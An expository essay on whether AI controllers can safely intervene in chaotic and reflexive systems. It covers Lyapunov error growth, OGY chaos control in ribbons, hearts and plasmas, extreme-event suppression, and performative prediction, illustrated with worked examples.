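# Whether AI systems can safely intervene in chaotic and reflexive systems they forecast

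## What it means to forecast a system and then act on it

A forecaster estimates what a system will do, while a controller acts on the system to produce a particular result. Different organisations often do these two jobs. For example, a weather service forecasts a storm, and a port authority decides whether to close the harbour. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now forecast weather, electricity demand, prices and disease, and some may also act on their forecasts. Once an AI system acts, its forecasts are partly about the results of its own actions. Whether it can act safely depends a good deal on the system it is acting on. In some systems tiny errors grow very quickly, and in some the participants respond to forecasts about them. These two difficulties need different remedies.

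### One loop, step by step

DeepMind (2018) described a system that runs the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it feeds readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks, which predict how different combinations of actions would change future energy use. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy its safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. The local control system then verifies the actions, according to Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*. The next readings, taken five minutes later, come from a building that those actions have already changed.

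That example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A *forecast* is an estimate of what a system will do. A *conditional forecast* is an estimate of what it would do if someone took a particular action, and the cooling system needs one for every option it compares. An *intervention* is an action that a person or machine takes on a system because of a forecast about it. The arrangement is a *closed loop*, in which a controller measures the system's state and uses the measurement to choose an action, which then changes the next measurement.

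*Control authority* is the set of actions that an AI agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal) may take without a person approving each one. It can change while the forecasting stays the same. Google's cooling system first made recommendations that people carried out. In 2018, DeepMind announced that the system now acted directly, with human operators supervising.

The loop of sensing, computing and acting is the central idea of control engineering. Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* explains that feedback can hold a steam engine at a constant speed whatever the load, but can also cause oscillations or runaway behaviour. It adds that ordinary reasoning about cause and effect works badly in a closed loop because each part influences the other, so one has to analyse the whole system.

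### When small errors grow

A *chaotic system* has fixed rules, yet tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that detailed forecasts fail after a limited time. The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average rate of that growth, and a positive one is the mark of chaos. While an error is small it follows roughly

error after t days = starting error × e^(λt),

which means that it doubles every 0.69/λ days.

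*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) gives the atmosphere a largest exponent of about 0.35 to 0.5 per day, and *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) gives 0.2 to 0.4. At 0.4, which lies in both ranges, the error doubles in 1.7 days. If the starting temperatures are wrong by a tenth of a degree, the error is about 0.7 degrees after five days and about 5.5 after ten, by which time the forecast may not be much better than knowing what the season is usually like. The growth stops around there, once the error is as large as the ordinary difference between one day's weather and another's. With measurements ten times better, the same 5.5-degree error arrives 5.8 days later, and each further tenfold improvement adds another 5.8 days. The result is quite sensitive to the exponent. Over ten days, an exponent of 0.2 multiplies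 the error by 7, and an exponent of 0.5 by almost 150.

Even this overstates how far ahead a forecaster can predict. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems with many scales of motion, from gusts to continental weather patterns. Errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and spread to larger ones, so each improvement in the starting measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before, and no measurement can extend it past a finite limit. This is the "butterfly effect" in the strict sense.

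None of this rules out control. Sensitivity works in both directions, and engineers have used it to steer chaotic systems with very small pushes.

### When people respond to the forecast

A *reflexive system* is one whose participants respond to forecasts about it, or to the actions of those who forecast it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928) that the tools of economic theory and statistics could not make economic forecasting possible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his argument that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. The forecast, however, was about what would have happened without that activity.

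Ludwig von Mises gave an example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people are told in May that a boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, which ends the boom early. This forecast is *self-defeating*, because publishing it or acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely. Morgenstern's description of this mechanism has held up better than his conclusion, which was probably too strong, since economists showed in 1954 that a forecast can in principle allow for its own effect and still come true.

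The opposite case is a *self-fulfilling forecast*, which makes its outcome more likely in the same two ways. The sociologist Robert Merton named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton thought this was peculiar to human affairs, and pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also saw that the error is hard to root out, because whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's collapse as proof that they were right all along.

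The investor George Soros did much to popularise the word "reflexivity", though in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2014) he credits the idea to others, including Merton, Keynes and Popper. On his account, people think both to understand the world (the "cognitive function") and to change it (the "manipulative function"), and each function interferes with the other. Whether "It is raining" is true doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but saying "I love you" affects the listener, whose reply may change the speaker's feelings.

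Soros confines reflexivity to situations with thinking participants, which now seems too narrow. A trading program that sells whenever a forecast turns downward moves the price just as a frightened person would, whether or not it thinks.

Better instruments help with chaos, at least for a while. They do little about reflexivity, because people's response to a forecast does not exist to be measured until the forecast is published. A secret forecast that nobody acts on cannot provoke a response, but small errors still grow as they would in a public one. Secrecy is also of limited use to an agent that intervenes, since others can often see its actions even when they cannot see its predictions.

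### Four domains on two axes

The weather, markets, epidemics and power grids differ on both counts.

| Domain | Growth of small errors | Response to forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Fast; errors double in about two days | None from the air itself |
| Markets | Hard to define, because the traders' own rules keep changing | Direct and often immediate |
| Epidemics | Errors in the growth rate compound | Through people's behaviour and public policy |
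| Power grids | Usually damped, with occasional large failures | Through operators, customers and automatic devices |

The atmosphere is the clearest example of a system that forecasts don't change. People respond to a hurricane forecast by boarding up windows or leaving town, which changes how much damage the storm does but not its course. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that change their own outcomes, lists weather prediction among the uses where feedback loops are less common. It also says that predictions affect outcomes whenever they concern people. By that standard, forecasts of markets and epidemics affect what they predict.

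Markets are hard to place on the first axis because the definition of chaos assumes fixed rules, and traders change their rules when they learn something, including what other traders' models predict. A market may well be very sensitive to small events, but it is not clear that a single exponent would describe that sensitivity, or that last year's exponent would apply this year.

An epidemic can grow fast without being chaotic. Suppose that cases rise by 10% a day. A count that is 10% too low today gives a forecast that is still 10% too low next month, so the relative error does not grow. But if a modeller puts the growth rate at 8% a day, the forecast will be more than 40% too low after thirty days. The growth rate depends on how many people each person meets, which depends on how worried people are, and so partly on the forecasts they have heard.

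The power grid differs from the other systems discussed here because engineers built it to be controllable. As Åström and Murray explain, electricity is hard to store, so production has to match consumption, and every generator on an alternating-current network has to turn in step with the others. Controllers at many levels keep production matched and the generators in step, and in an emergency they can lower the voltage, split the network or cut off some customers. Large failures still happen occasionally. Connecting regional grids has sometimes produced slow oscillations between distant regions, which nobody would find by studying one region alone.

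AI is entering this domain mostly as a tool for forecasting and advice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding tools that help manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

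### What "safe" means

An AI agent's control of a system is *safe* if, with the agent's own effects and other parties' responses counted, the chance of the system leaving a stated acceptable range stays below a stated bound, and there is a way back. In symbols, for a range R, a period T and a bound δ, the first part is

P(the system leaves R at some time during T, given that the agent acts and others respond) < δ.

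For a data centre, R might be a range of temperatures, T a year and δ one in ten thousand. People who agree about the facts may still choose different values, but they have to state their choices to use the definition.

An agent deciding whether to intervene needs the probability of an outcome given that it acts, and most of the difficulty comes from that condition. Records from before the agent arrived give the probability of the outcome without the agent in the system. A simulation in which the other participants carry on as before also gives the wrong probability, because it leaves out their responses to the agent.

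The way back is a separate requirement because the probability estimate may be wrong. In an engineered system it can be a *fallback controller*, a simpler and well-understood controller that takes over when the main one leaves its permitted range. It also helps if people can find out what went wrong, but one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why. Some interventions, such as publishing a forecast of a bank failure, cannot be undone.

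### Why a good forecaster may be a bad controller

A model can predict a system very well and still be unfit to run it. Åström and Murray give a small example with two systems that, given a constant input, climb over a few seconds to 100 times that input. The systems are identical except that the second has two extra lags of a fortieth of a second each, and when their responses are plotted together, the difference is barely visible. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a page from the documentation of a control-engineering software library, makes the same comparison and notes that with noisy data it would be very hard to tell which model fits better. A forecaster who used the first system as a model of the second would therefore score almost perfectly.

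Suppose feedback sets each system's input at every moment to the gap between the desired output and the actual output. The first system settles almost at once, while the second swings back and forth, further each time. The feedback speeds up the response to hundredths of a second, and on that timescale the two small lags are no longer negligible. By the time a correction takes effect, the output has already passed its target, and the correction pushes it further away.

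The remedy is to react less strongly. JuliaControl finds that the second system behaves well if the controller responds at a fifth of its original strength. The threshold, which measures of forecast accuracy don't reveal, is about 0.84 of the original strength.

Systems that look different when left alone can also behave almost identically under feedback. JuliaControl and the textbook both include a third system that, unlike the first, is unstable when left alone, but the two are nearly indistinguishable under feedback. Engineers designed the Vinnicombe metric, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how far apart systems are when feedback is applied. JuliaControl computes a distance of 0.02 between these two systems and 0.89 between the pair that look alike without feedback.

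The gap between forecasting and control can be even wider in chaotic systems. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models, which are excellent forecasters, lack the butterfly effect. The models react to changes in their starting conditions, but they miss the very rapid growth of the tiniest disturbances because they learn from coarse data that leaves out small and fast motions. The AI model Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps forecasts usefully for 9.3 days, while the version with 1-hour steps has much more realistic error growth but forecasts usefully for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not discuss control, but anyone who wanted to change the weather through small interventions would need a model that gets the growth of small disturbances right, and the versions that forecast best get it wrong.

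In reflexive systems, even a forecast's accuracy score is hard to interpret. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, point out that a self-fulfilling forecast gives no error signal. For example, if a program predicts crime in a district, the police may send more patrols, which record more crime and make the prediction look correct. Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples that I think are relevant here.

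Acting on a forecast can change whether it comes true, so accuracy alone can rank a harmful model above a helpful one. When a model gives a patient a high risk of soon being back in hospital, the score prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, and the prediction turns out false. A model that predicts which patients will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a high score, and if the patient then dies, the prediction turns out true.

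## How small actions can steer a chaotic system

Chaotic systems amplify small disturbances exponentially. This makes long-range forecasts unreliable, because small measurement errors grow, but it also lets a small push steer the system. Ott and Spano (1995) call this combination paradoxical in *Controlling Chaos*.

The *logistic map* is a standard small example. It is a rule for updating a number x between 0 and 1:

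next x = r × x × (1 − x),

where r is a fixed setting. Weiss, Garfinkel and colleagues (1994), in *Chaos and Chaos Control in Biology*, ran the rule with r = 4 from two starting values, 0.2000000 and 0.2000001. The runs were almost identical for about 20 steps and then rapidly separated. A forecaster who knows the starting value to only seven decimal places therefore has little to say about step 30. But anyone who can move x by one ten-millionth at the start can completely change where it is at step 30. Without chaos, according to a review by Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), *The control of chaos*, the push generally has to be about as large as the motion it is meant to change.

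It is hard to know which push to give. Choosing a push for its effect 30 steps later requires a model as good as one that can forecast 30 steps ahead, and chaos prevents such forecasts. The usual solution is to look only one step ahead, and to measure and correct again at every step.

### The Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) turned this idea into a general method, now known as OGY. It relies on the infinitely many *unstable periodic orbits* that chaotic motion typically contains. These are patterns that would repeat for ever if the system were exactly on them, but any deviation from them grows. The system comes close to each orbit from time to time and then moves away. The simplest kind of orbit is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged.

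The method has five steps:

1. Record the system and look for moments when it returns almost exactly to an earlier state, which show that an unstable periodic orbit is nearby. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
2. Estimate from the data how fast deviations from that orbit grow, and how far the orbit moves when some adjustable setting, such as a voltage, changes slightly.
3. Leave the system alone until it happens to come close to the orbit.
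4. Change the setting by a small amount, calculated so that the next state lands on the orbit or on a path that leads into it.
5. Measure the new state, and repeat the correction for as long as control is wanted.

Controlling a chaotic system with small adjustments doesn't require knowing its equations. Ott and colleagues reconstruct the system's state from successive measurements of a single quantity. They also argue that chaos can be an advantage to a designer, because an operator can use tiny adjustments to switch one machine between many different orbits. If a machine's motion is already regular, small adjustments change that motion only slightly.

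In most real systems, deviations grow in some directions and shrink in others. Weiss and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle. The ball rolls off sideways, towards a stirrup, but if it is on the centreline near the front or back, it rolls towards the middle. The controller therefore only has to correct the sideways error. OGY does this by moving the saddle under the ball, and a later variant, used on heart tissue, nudges the ball instead.

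### A worked example

With r = 3.9 the logistic map is chaotic. It has a fixed point at 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744, where the slope of the rule is 2 − r = −1.9. A small deviation from the fixed point therefore changes sign and almost doubles at each step. Raising r by a small amount Δr also raises the next x, by x(1 − x)Δr, which is about 0.19Δr near the fixed point. Together these give

next deviation ≈ −1.9 × deviation + 0.19 × Δr.

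The right-hand side is zero when Δr is about 10 times the deviation. Suppose x is 0.754, a deviation of 0.01. The controller raises r by about 0.1 for one step, a change of under 3%, and the next x is about 0.743. A deviation of roughly −0.0009 remains because the formula leaves out the curvature of the rule. Correcting that takes a change in r of about −0.009, which leaves a deviation of less than 0.00001, so without noise, holding the system there takes almost no further change in r.

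The main cost is in waiting. If r may change by at most 0.1, the controller can act only when x is within 0.01 of the fixed point. If x visited all parts of its range equally often, this would happen on about one step in 50. A limit ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer. For systems with one growing and one shrinking direction, Ott and colleagues derived the relation

average wait ∝ (largest allowed nudge)^(−γ), with γ = 1 + ½ ln|λᵤ| / ln(1/|λₛ|),

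where λᵤ and λₛ are the factors by which deviations grow and shrink at each step. Their test case was the Hénon map, a two-variable relative of the logistic map. At its standard settings γ is about 1.18, so a tenfold smaller nudge means a wait about 15 times as long.

A technique called targeting uses small pushes to shorten the wait for a chaotic system to reach a chosen state. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment to move a chaotic system rapidly from an arbitrary starting state to a chosen one. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, targeting can cut waiting times by orders of magnitude.

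Missing even a few corrections is serious. If the controller misses five steps, a deviation of 0.01 grows to roughly 0.01 × 1.9⁵, or about 0.25. The formula would then require a change in r of about 2.5, which is far outside both the permitted range and the region where the formula is accurate. The controller can only stop adjusting r and wait for x to come back.

The method can work with a fairly poor model as long as corrections are frequent. With a correction at every step, small deviations shrink even if every nudge is too strong or too weak by the same proportion, as long as that error is below 1/1.9, or about 53%. With one correction every five steps, deviations grow about 25-fold between corrections, and the tolerable error falls to 4%.

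### How much information control needs

Control theorists have worked out the minimum rate at which information has to reach a controller. The *data-rate theorem*, as Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, states it, applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. In bits per step, the rate R has to satisfy

R ≥ log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + …,

where the sum includes every growth factor larger than 1. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the earliest versions to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. They also credit Nair and colleagues with extending it to nonlinear systems held at an equilibrium, for which the growth factors are those of small deviations. For the fixed point of the logistic map, the minimum is log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93 bits per step.

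Suppose the controller knows only that the deviation lies in a certain interval. After one step, the interval is 1.9 times as wide. A one-bit message ("left half" or "right half") then halves it to 0.95 times its original width, so the uncertainty slowly shrinks. At any average rate below 0.93 bits per step, the uncertainty grows faster than the messages can reduce it, however much computation the controller does.

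The theorem allows infrequent measurements. One message every five steps is enough in principle if it carries at least 4.6 bits, which means distinguishing at least 25 cases. But real systems also have noise, and its effects grow between measurements. If x has to stay within 0.01 of the fixed point, a controller can tolerate random disturbances of nearly 0.01 per step when it measures and corrects at every step, but only about 0.0004 when it does so every fifth step.

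Delay causes a similar problem. Kawan and Yüksel assume that the controller receives each message immediately. If a message arrives late, the controller has to work out how the system has changed since the measurement. Over ten steps, errors grow by a factor of 1.9¹⁰, or about 600, so a measurement accurate to 0.001 is almost useless for estimating the present state.

The theorem adds up the contributions of all the growing directions, so a system with many of them needs much more information. Ten directions, each with a growth factor of 1.9, would require 9.3 bits per step, along with sensors that can tell the directions apart and actuators that can affect all of them.

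A less demanding goal can reduce the rate at which a controller needs information. Kawan studied how to keep a system inside a chaotic region without choosing its exact path. For the class of systems in that analysis, the required rate is at least the total instability minus the part that doesn't lead out of the region. If the region attracts nearby states, the required rate is zero. In the logistic map at r = 3.9, for example, x stays between 0 and 1 even if the controller has no information about it. If safety means staying within an acceptable range, it may therefore take much less information than holding a system at a particular point. When a system already tends to stay in range, the controller might only have to correct occasional departures.

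### From a metal ribbon to heart muscle

The first OGY experiment came within a year of the theory. As Boccaletti and colleagues describe it, William Ditto and co-workers clamped the lower end of a 10-centimetre ribbon of magnetic alloy whose stiffness depends strongly on the surrounding magnetic field. A field oscillating 0.85 times a second made the free part swing chaotically. A light sensor measured the ribbon's position once per cycle, and 2,350 measurements were enough to map how each position led to the next. By making small changes to a steady background field, the controller held the ribbon in a regular swing for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, with perturbations of at most 9%. It could also hold a swing that repeated every two cycles.

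The long run is good evidence that the method can work despite ordinary laboratory noise and an imperfect map. But the ribbon was an easy case, because a few strongly localised modes of motion describe it well and the control calculation took about a thousandth as long as one swing.

Heart muscle was harder to control because no property of the whole tissue could change quickly enough for OGY, so the controller acted on the beats themselves. *Controlling Cardiac Chaos* (Garfinkel 1992) reports experiments on pieces of rabbit heart in which the drug ouabain had produced an irregular beat. A computer measured the intervals between beats for 5 to 60 seconds, located the unstable regular rhythm, and triggered some beats early with an electrical pulse. The pulses could shorten an interval but not directly lengthen one.

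The controller made the beating regular in 8 of 11 runs, usually in a pattern that repeated every three beats. When the researchers switched it off, the irregular beating returned. On average, the controller stimulated no more than one beat in three. Pulses at a fixed rate often made the irregularity worse and never restored a regular rhythm, even at nearly the same average rate, which shows that the controller worked because of how it timed its pulses.

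It is less clear that the experiment controlled chaos specifically. *Progress toward controlling in vivo fibrillating sheep atria*, a 2002 review by Gauthier, Hall and colleagues, describes a dispute on this point. Tests for unstable orbits can find them even in very noisy data, and two researchers suggested that the rabbit method could work on rhythms driven by chance. Which explanation is right matters a good deal to anyone who wants to extend the method to other chaotic systems, though it would matter little to a patient. Garfinkel also cautioned that the drug-induced rhythm had not been shown to be relevant to human disease.

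### Where the method breaks down

Gauthier and colleagues tried a related method on living sheep whose atria, the upper chambers of the heart, were fibrillating. In fibrillation, waves of electrical activity move irregularly across the muscle. The controller measured the activity at one point and delivered small shocks at another nearby, while a grid of 324 electrodes recorded how far the effect spread. In 80 trials on two animals, the feedback did not make the rhythm regular, and the local rate fell noticeably in only one trial.

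The researchers suggest two explanations. The shocks often arrived while the tissue was still recovering from the previous beat and could not respond. This is a problem with how the shocks were delivered, and better timing might fix it. The second explanation is more fundamental. A fibrillating heart is irregular in space as well as time, so control at a single point may be unable to organise the rest. This was less of a problem in the rabbit experiment, which used a small piece of muscle.

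Work on hearts has continued, partly because high-energy shocks, the standard treatment for fibrillation, have serious side effects. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *Chaos Control* page lists tissue damage, severe pain and a worse prognosis among them. In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamics in Frog Hearts Using Perturbative Pacing*, Pinson, Toye and Fenton found that small changes in the timing of electrical pulses can alter chaotic rhythms in frog hearts kept alive outside the body. Their protocol changes the timing by fixed amounts, and a version that adapts to the heart in real time is still a goal. *Controlling Cardiac Chaos with Multiphase Pacing* reports that simple oscillating changes in timing can end chaos at some pacing rates and induce it at others, so the same intervention can do harm if it is badly tuned.

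Control of a chaotic system can fail if conditions drift or the controller is too slow. In a laser experiment that Boccaletti and colleagues review, small kicks to the power supply steadied the laser's output. But when the laser was strongly chaotic, later changes to the pumping power destroyed the control, and the operators had to readjust the controller. The light also fluctuated about as fast as a computer could calculate an OGY correction, or faster, so the experimenters used a rule that needed less calculation.

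Noise usually causes intermittent failures, which may be more dangerous than a constant small error. When Ott and colleagues added noise to the Hénon map, the state stayed near the fixed point for long periods, but occasionally a large disturbance pushed it into a burst of chaos, and the controller had to wait for it to return. Such bursts are a nuisance in a laboratory, but a single one in a power station might be the accident the controller was meant to prevent.

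Some orbits also cannot be controlled by adjusting a particular setting. If changing the setting moves the saddle only forwards or backwards, it cannot correct a ball that is falling sideways. Boccaletti and colleagues call such points uncontrollable by small perturbations. The controller needs a different actuator for them, because a better forecast does not help.

### Acting only when an extreme event is near

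It is often unnecessary to hold a chaotic system on one orbit. A power company or a flood agency might accept irregular behaviour as long as the worst events do not happen. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2019) describes a controller designed to prevent such events in a simulated two-dimensional chaotic fluid. The events are occasional bursts in which the fluid loses energy to friction much faster than usual.

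Before a burst, energy moves abruptly from one large wave pattern in the flow to a smaller one, so the strength of the large pattern gives a warning. Farazmand and Sapsis used long simulations to estimate how likely a burst was to follow shortly after each strength of the pattern. They counted energy loss as a burst when it was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The warning had a false-positive rate of 0.85% and a false-negative rate of 0.26%.

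The controller damps the smaller pattern in proportion to the estimated probability, so it is almost inactive most of the time. It eliminated the extreme bursts at all four Reynolds numbers (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) in the study, which ranged from 40 to 100, and hardly changed the flow's ordinary behaviour. When the researchers instead used the smaller pattern itself as the warning sign, some extreme bursts still occurred, presumably because the transfer of energy was already under way by the time the damping was triggered.

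In *Data-driven prediction and prevention of extreme events in a spatially extended excitable system*, Bialonski, Ansmann and Kantz (2015) gave their controller less information. They simulated a chain of 100 connected units that can fire somewhat like nerve cells, with waves of firing occasionally spreading along the chain. The predictor did not have the equations of motion and received only one of each unit's two variables. To make a forecast, it found the most similar moment in a training record containing just 13 extreme events and used what happened next as its prediction.

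At a lead time of 30 time units, this caught only 26% of events. But the controller made a new forecast every 10 time units, so it had up to three chances to catch each event, and its accuracy improved as the event approached. When it predicted an event, it nudged up to three units near the expected starting point. No extreme events occurred during a run of 204,000 time units, compared with about 31 expected without control.

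The run also produced many unnecessary interventions. Of 262 alarms, 74 (28%) were false, even though fewer than 0.4% of all forecasts gave a false alarm. Extreme events are rare, so nearly every forecast is a chance for a false alarm, and even a low error rate produces many of them relative to correct alarms. The 188 correct alarms far exceeded the 31 expected events. Bialonski and colleagues explain that a nudge sometimes only delayed an event, which the controller then had to prevent again.

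Forty time units before the onset of one closely examined event, the smallest effective nudge was about 0.0001 near the starting point and about 100 at a distant unit. After the onset, even nearby units needed nudges orders of magnitude larger. Control with such small nudges depends on acting early and in the right place, but early forecasts are the least reliable. False alarms do little harm in this simulation, but the same controller might be unacceptable if each intervention meant closing a port or cutting off a district's electricity.

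Both studies are simulations, which makes their success easier to measure. Bialonski and colleagues could tell a correct alarm from a false one because they also ran a copy of the system without the nudge, which can't be done with a real river or power grid. Farazmand and Sapsis say that to test their method on a laboratory version of their flow, experimenters would need high-speed measurements of the fluid and would first have to check that bursts arise in the same way. They also think controlling bursts confined to one part of a flow is out of reach for now, because a controller would have to track each burst's location in real time.

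### Learned control of fusion plasma

The most impressive physical demonstrations involving AI come from fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to split into charged particles. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes its vertical position unstable. Controlling this instability is much like holding the logistic map at its fixed point, although the instability is not itself chaos. In both cases, a small deviation grows quickly, so the controller has to correct it early.

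In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. The network then controlled TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and also maintained two separate plasmas at once. The training discouraged the network from entering conditions that the simulator represented poorly. This is sensible, since a learning system may otherwise find strategies that work only because the simulator is wrong.

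Seo, Kim and colleagues used forecasts to control a fusion plasma in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024). In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which can end the experiment. The researchers used past experiments on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to train a model that makes conditional forecasts of how likely tearing is after a given action. A second network learned to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the predicted risk below a threshold. In tests on the tokamak, it kept the plasma stable in conditions where tearing was a serious danger.

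Shutting a plasma down safely is another difficult stage. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 311 plasma pulses, only five of which were in the high-performance range that matters most for a reactor. They then used reinforcement learning to design shutdown sequences meant to stay safe across the model's uncertainties, and experiments showed statistically significant improvements. The model also made useful predictions for a plasma current 20% above the baseline, but this modest extrapolation is little evidence of how it would perform on a different machine.

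### What the successful cases have in common

The physical systems in these experiments were all contained. The ribbon could only swing. A plasma that escapes control ends the pulse and may damage the machine, but the operators can usually start another pulse. The sensors and controllers were also fast compared with the growth of deviations. The data-rate theorem and the effects of delay suggest that this speed is close to a requirement. The researchers could also repeat their trials, recording thousands of ribbon swings or training on hundreds of plasma pulses.

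Attempts to steer weather with small pushes have so far succeeded mainly in simulation, because the atmosphere has too many growing directions for the simple form of OGY and there is only one atmosphere to practise on. Markets generate data quickly, but traders can gain by anticipating the controller, which nothing in a ribbon, a heart or a plasma can do. The logistic map's growth factor of 1.9 stays the same whether or not a controller is using it, but if a controller nudged a market in a regular way, traders who noticed the pattern could buy or sell ahead of the next nudge and so change its effect.

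## How a forecast changes the outcome it predicts

In the simplest kind of reflexive system, a group of people respond to a single forecaster. Suppose that a navigation app forecasts the morning delay on a bridge. If it forecasts no delay, drivers crowd onto the bridge and wait 60 minutes. For each minute of delay that it forecasts, enough drivers choose another route to shorten the real delay by half a minute. In symbols,

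delay = 60 + b × forecast, with b = −0.5.

Each week the app's developers *retrain* it, which means fitting it to the latest data, here by using last week's delay as this week's forecast. If the first forecast is 60 minutes, the delay is 30. A forecast of 30 then leads to a delay of 45, a forecast of 45 leads to 37.5, and the figures settle at 40. A forecast of 40 produces a delay of 40, so retraining no longer changes anything. Anyone who looked only at those later weeks would see a perfect forecast and no sign that it affects the traffic.

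### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of loop a general mathematical form in the original paper on *performative prediction*, where deploying a model changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. θ stands for the numbers that define a model, and the *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of the data when that model is in use. In the bridge example, θ is the forecast, and D(θ) is a delay of 60 − 0.5θ minutes.

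A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model θ does on a data point z. Developers usually train a model by minimising its average loss on data they already have. Once the model is in use, what counts is its *performative risk*, the average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, where each model's risk is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

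Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data distribution can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The size of a shift is the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The *curvature* γ is the least that the slope of the loss rises when the parameters change by one unit. A high γ means that the data determine the best model precisely. The *smoothness* β is the most that the slope can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. After each round of retraining, the distance to the stable model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before.

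For the bridge, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is met when b is between −1 and 1. At b = −0.5, the forecast's distance from its stable value halves every week, so a forecast that starts 20 minutes away is within 0.1 minutes after eight weeks. At b = −0.9, this would take 51 weeks.

All the conditions matter. Without curvature, for example, retraining can alternate forever between two extreme models, however weak their influence on the data. The theorem also assumes that people respond to a given model the same way every time, which wouldn't be true of drivers who have learned to distrust the app.

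### When retraining does not settle

Suppose drivers react more strongly, with b = −1.2. One forecast still matches its own outcome, at 60/2.2 or about 27.3 minutes. But if the developers start at 30, retraining moves the forecast to 24, 31.2, 22.6 and 32.9, further from 27.3 each time. After about a dozen rounds, the formula gives a negative delay. If the real delay stops at zero instead, the forecast ends up alternating between 0 and 60 minutes, and every week it is wrong by 60 minutes, the largest possible error.

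The drivers follow the same rule throughout, so the growing swings come from the retraining. Slower updating removes them. If the developers move the forecast only halfway towards the latest delay, it goes from 30 to 27 and then to 27.3. In general, with an update rate r (the fraction of the gap that they close each time), the error after each round is the previous error multiplied by

1 − r × (1 − b).

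Errors shrink toward zero if this factor is between −1 and 1. For b = −1.2, any rate below about 0.91 meets this condition. Averaging over all past weeks also slows the updates, and the forecast moves from 30 to 24, then 27.6, then 27.4.

Slower updating does not stabilize forecasts when the response to them is strong and self-fulfilling. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) applies the same kind of linear model to a video platform that displays a video more prominently if it predicts that people will watch it for longer. At b = 0.5, forecasts that start at 60 rise to 90 and 105 and settle at 120, twice what people would watch without the extra prominence. At b = 1.2, they go from 60 to 132 and 218 and keep growing. The factor above is then larger than 1 at any update rate, so updating more slowly slows the growth but does not stop it.

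Hardt's remedy adds a penalty for large forecasts to the loss. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining divides each new forecast by 1 + δ and converges whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. At b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the forecasts settle at 200, but they are biased because the outcome is then 300. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, also warn that a heavier penalty can remove the stable models that were worth finding.

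Measuring the response is often better. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough in the linear model. When the bridge forecasts go from 30 to 24 to 31.2, they change by −6 and then by +7.2, and the ratio of the changes is b = −1.2. The developers can then calculate the stable forecast of 27.3 directly. This works only if the response stays the same from week to week, and noise in the measured delays would distort the ratio.

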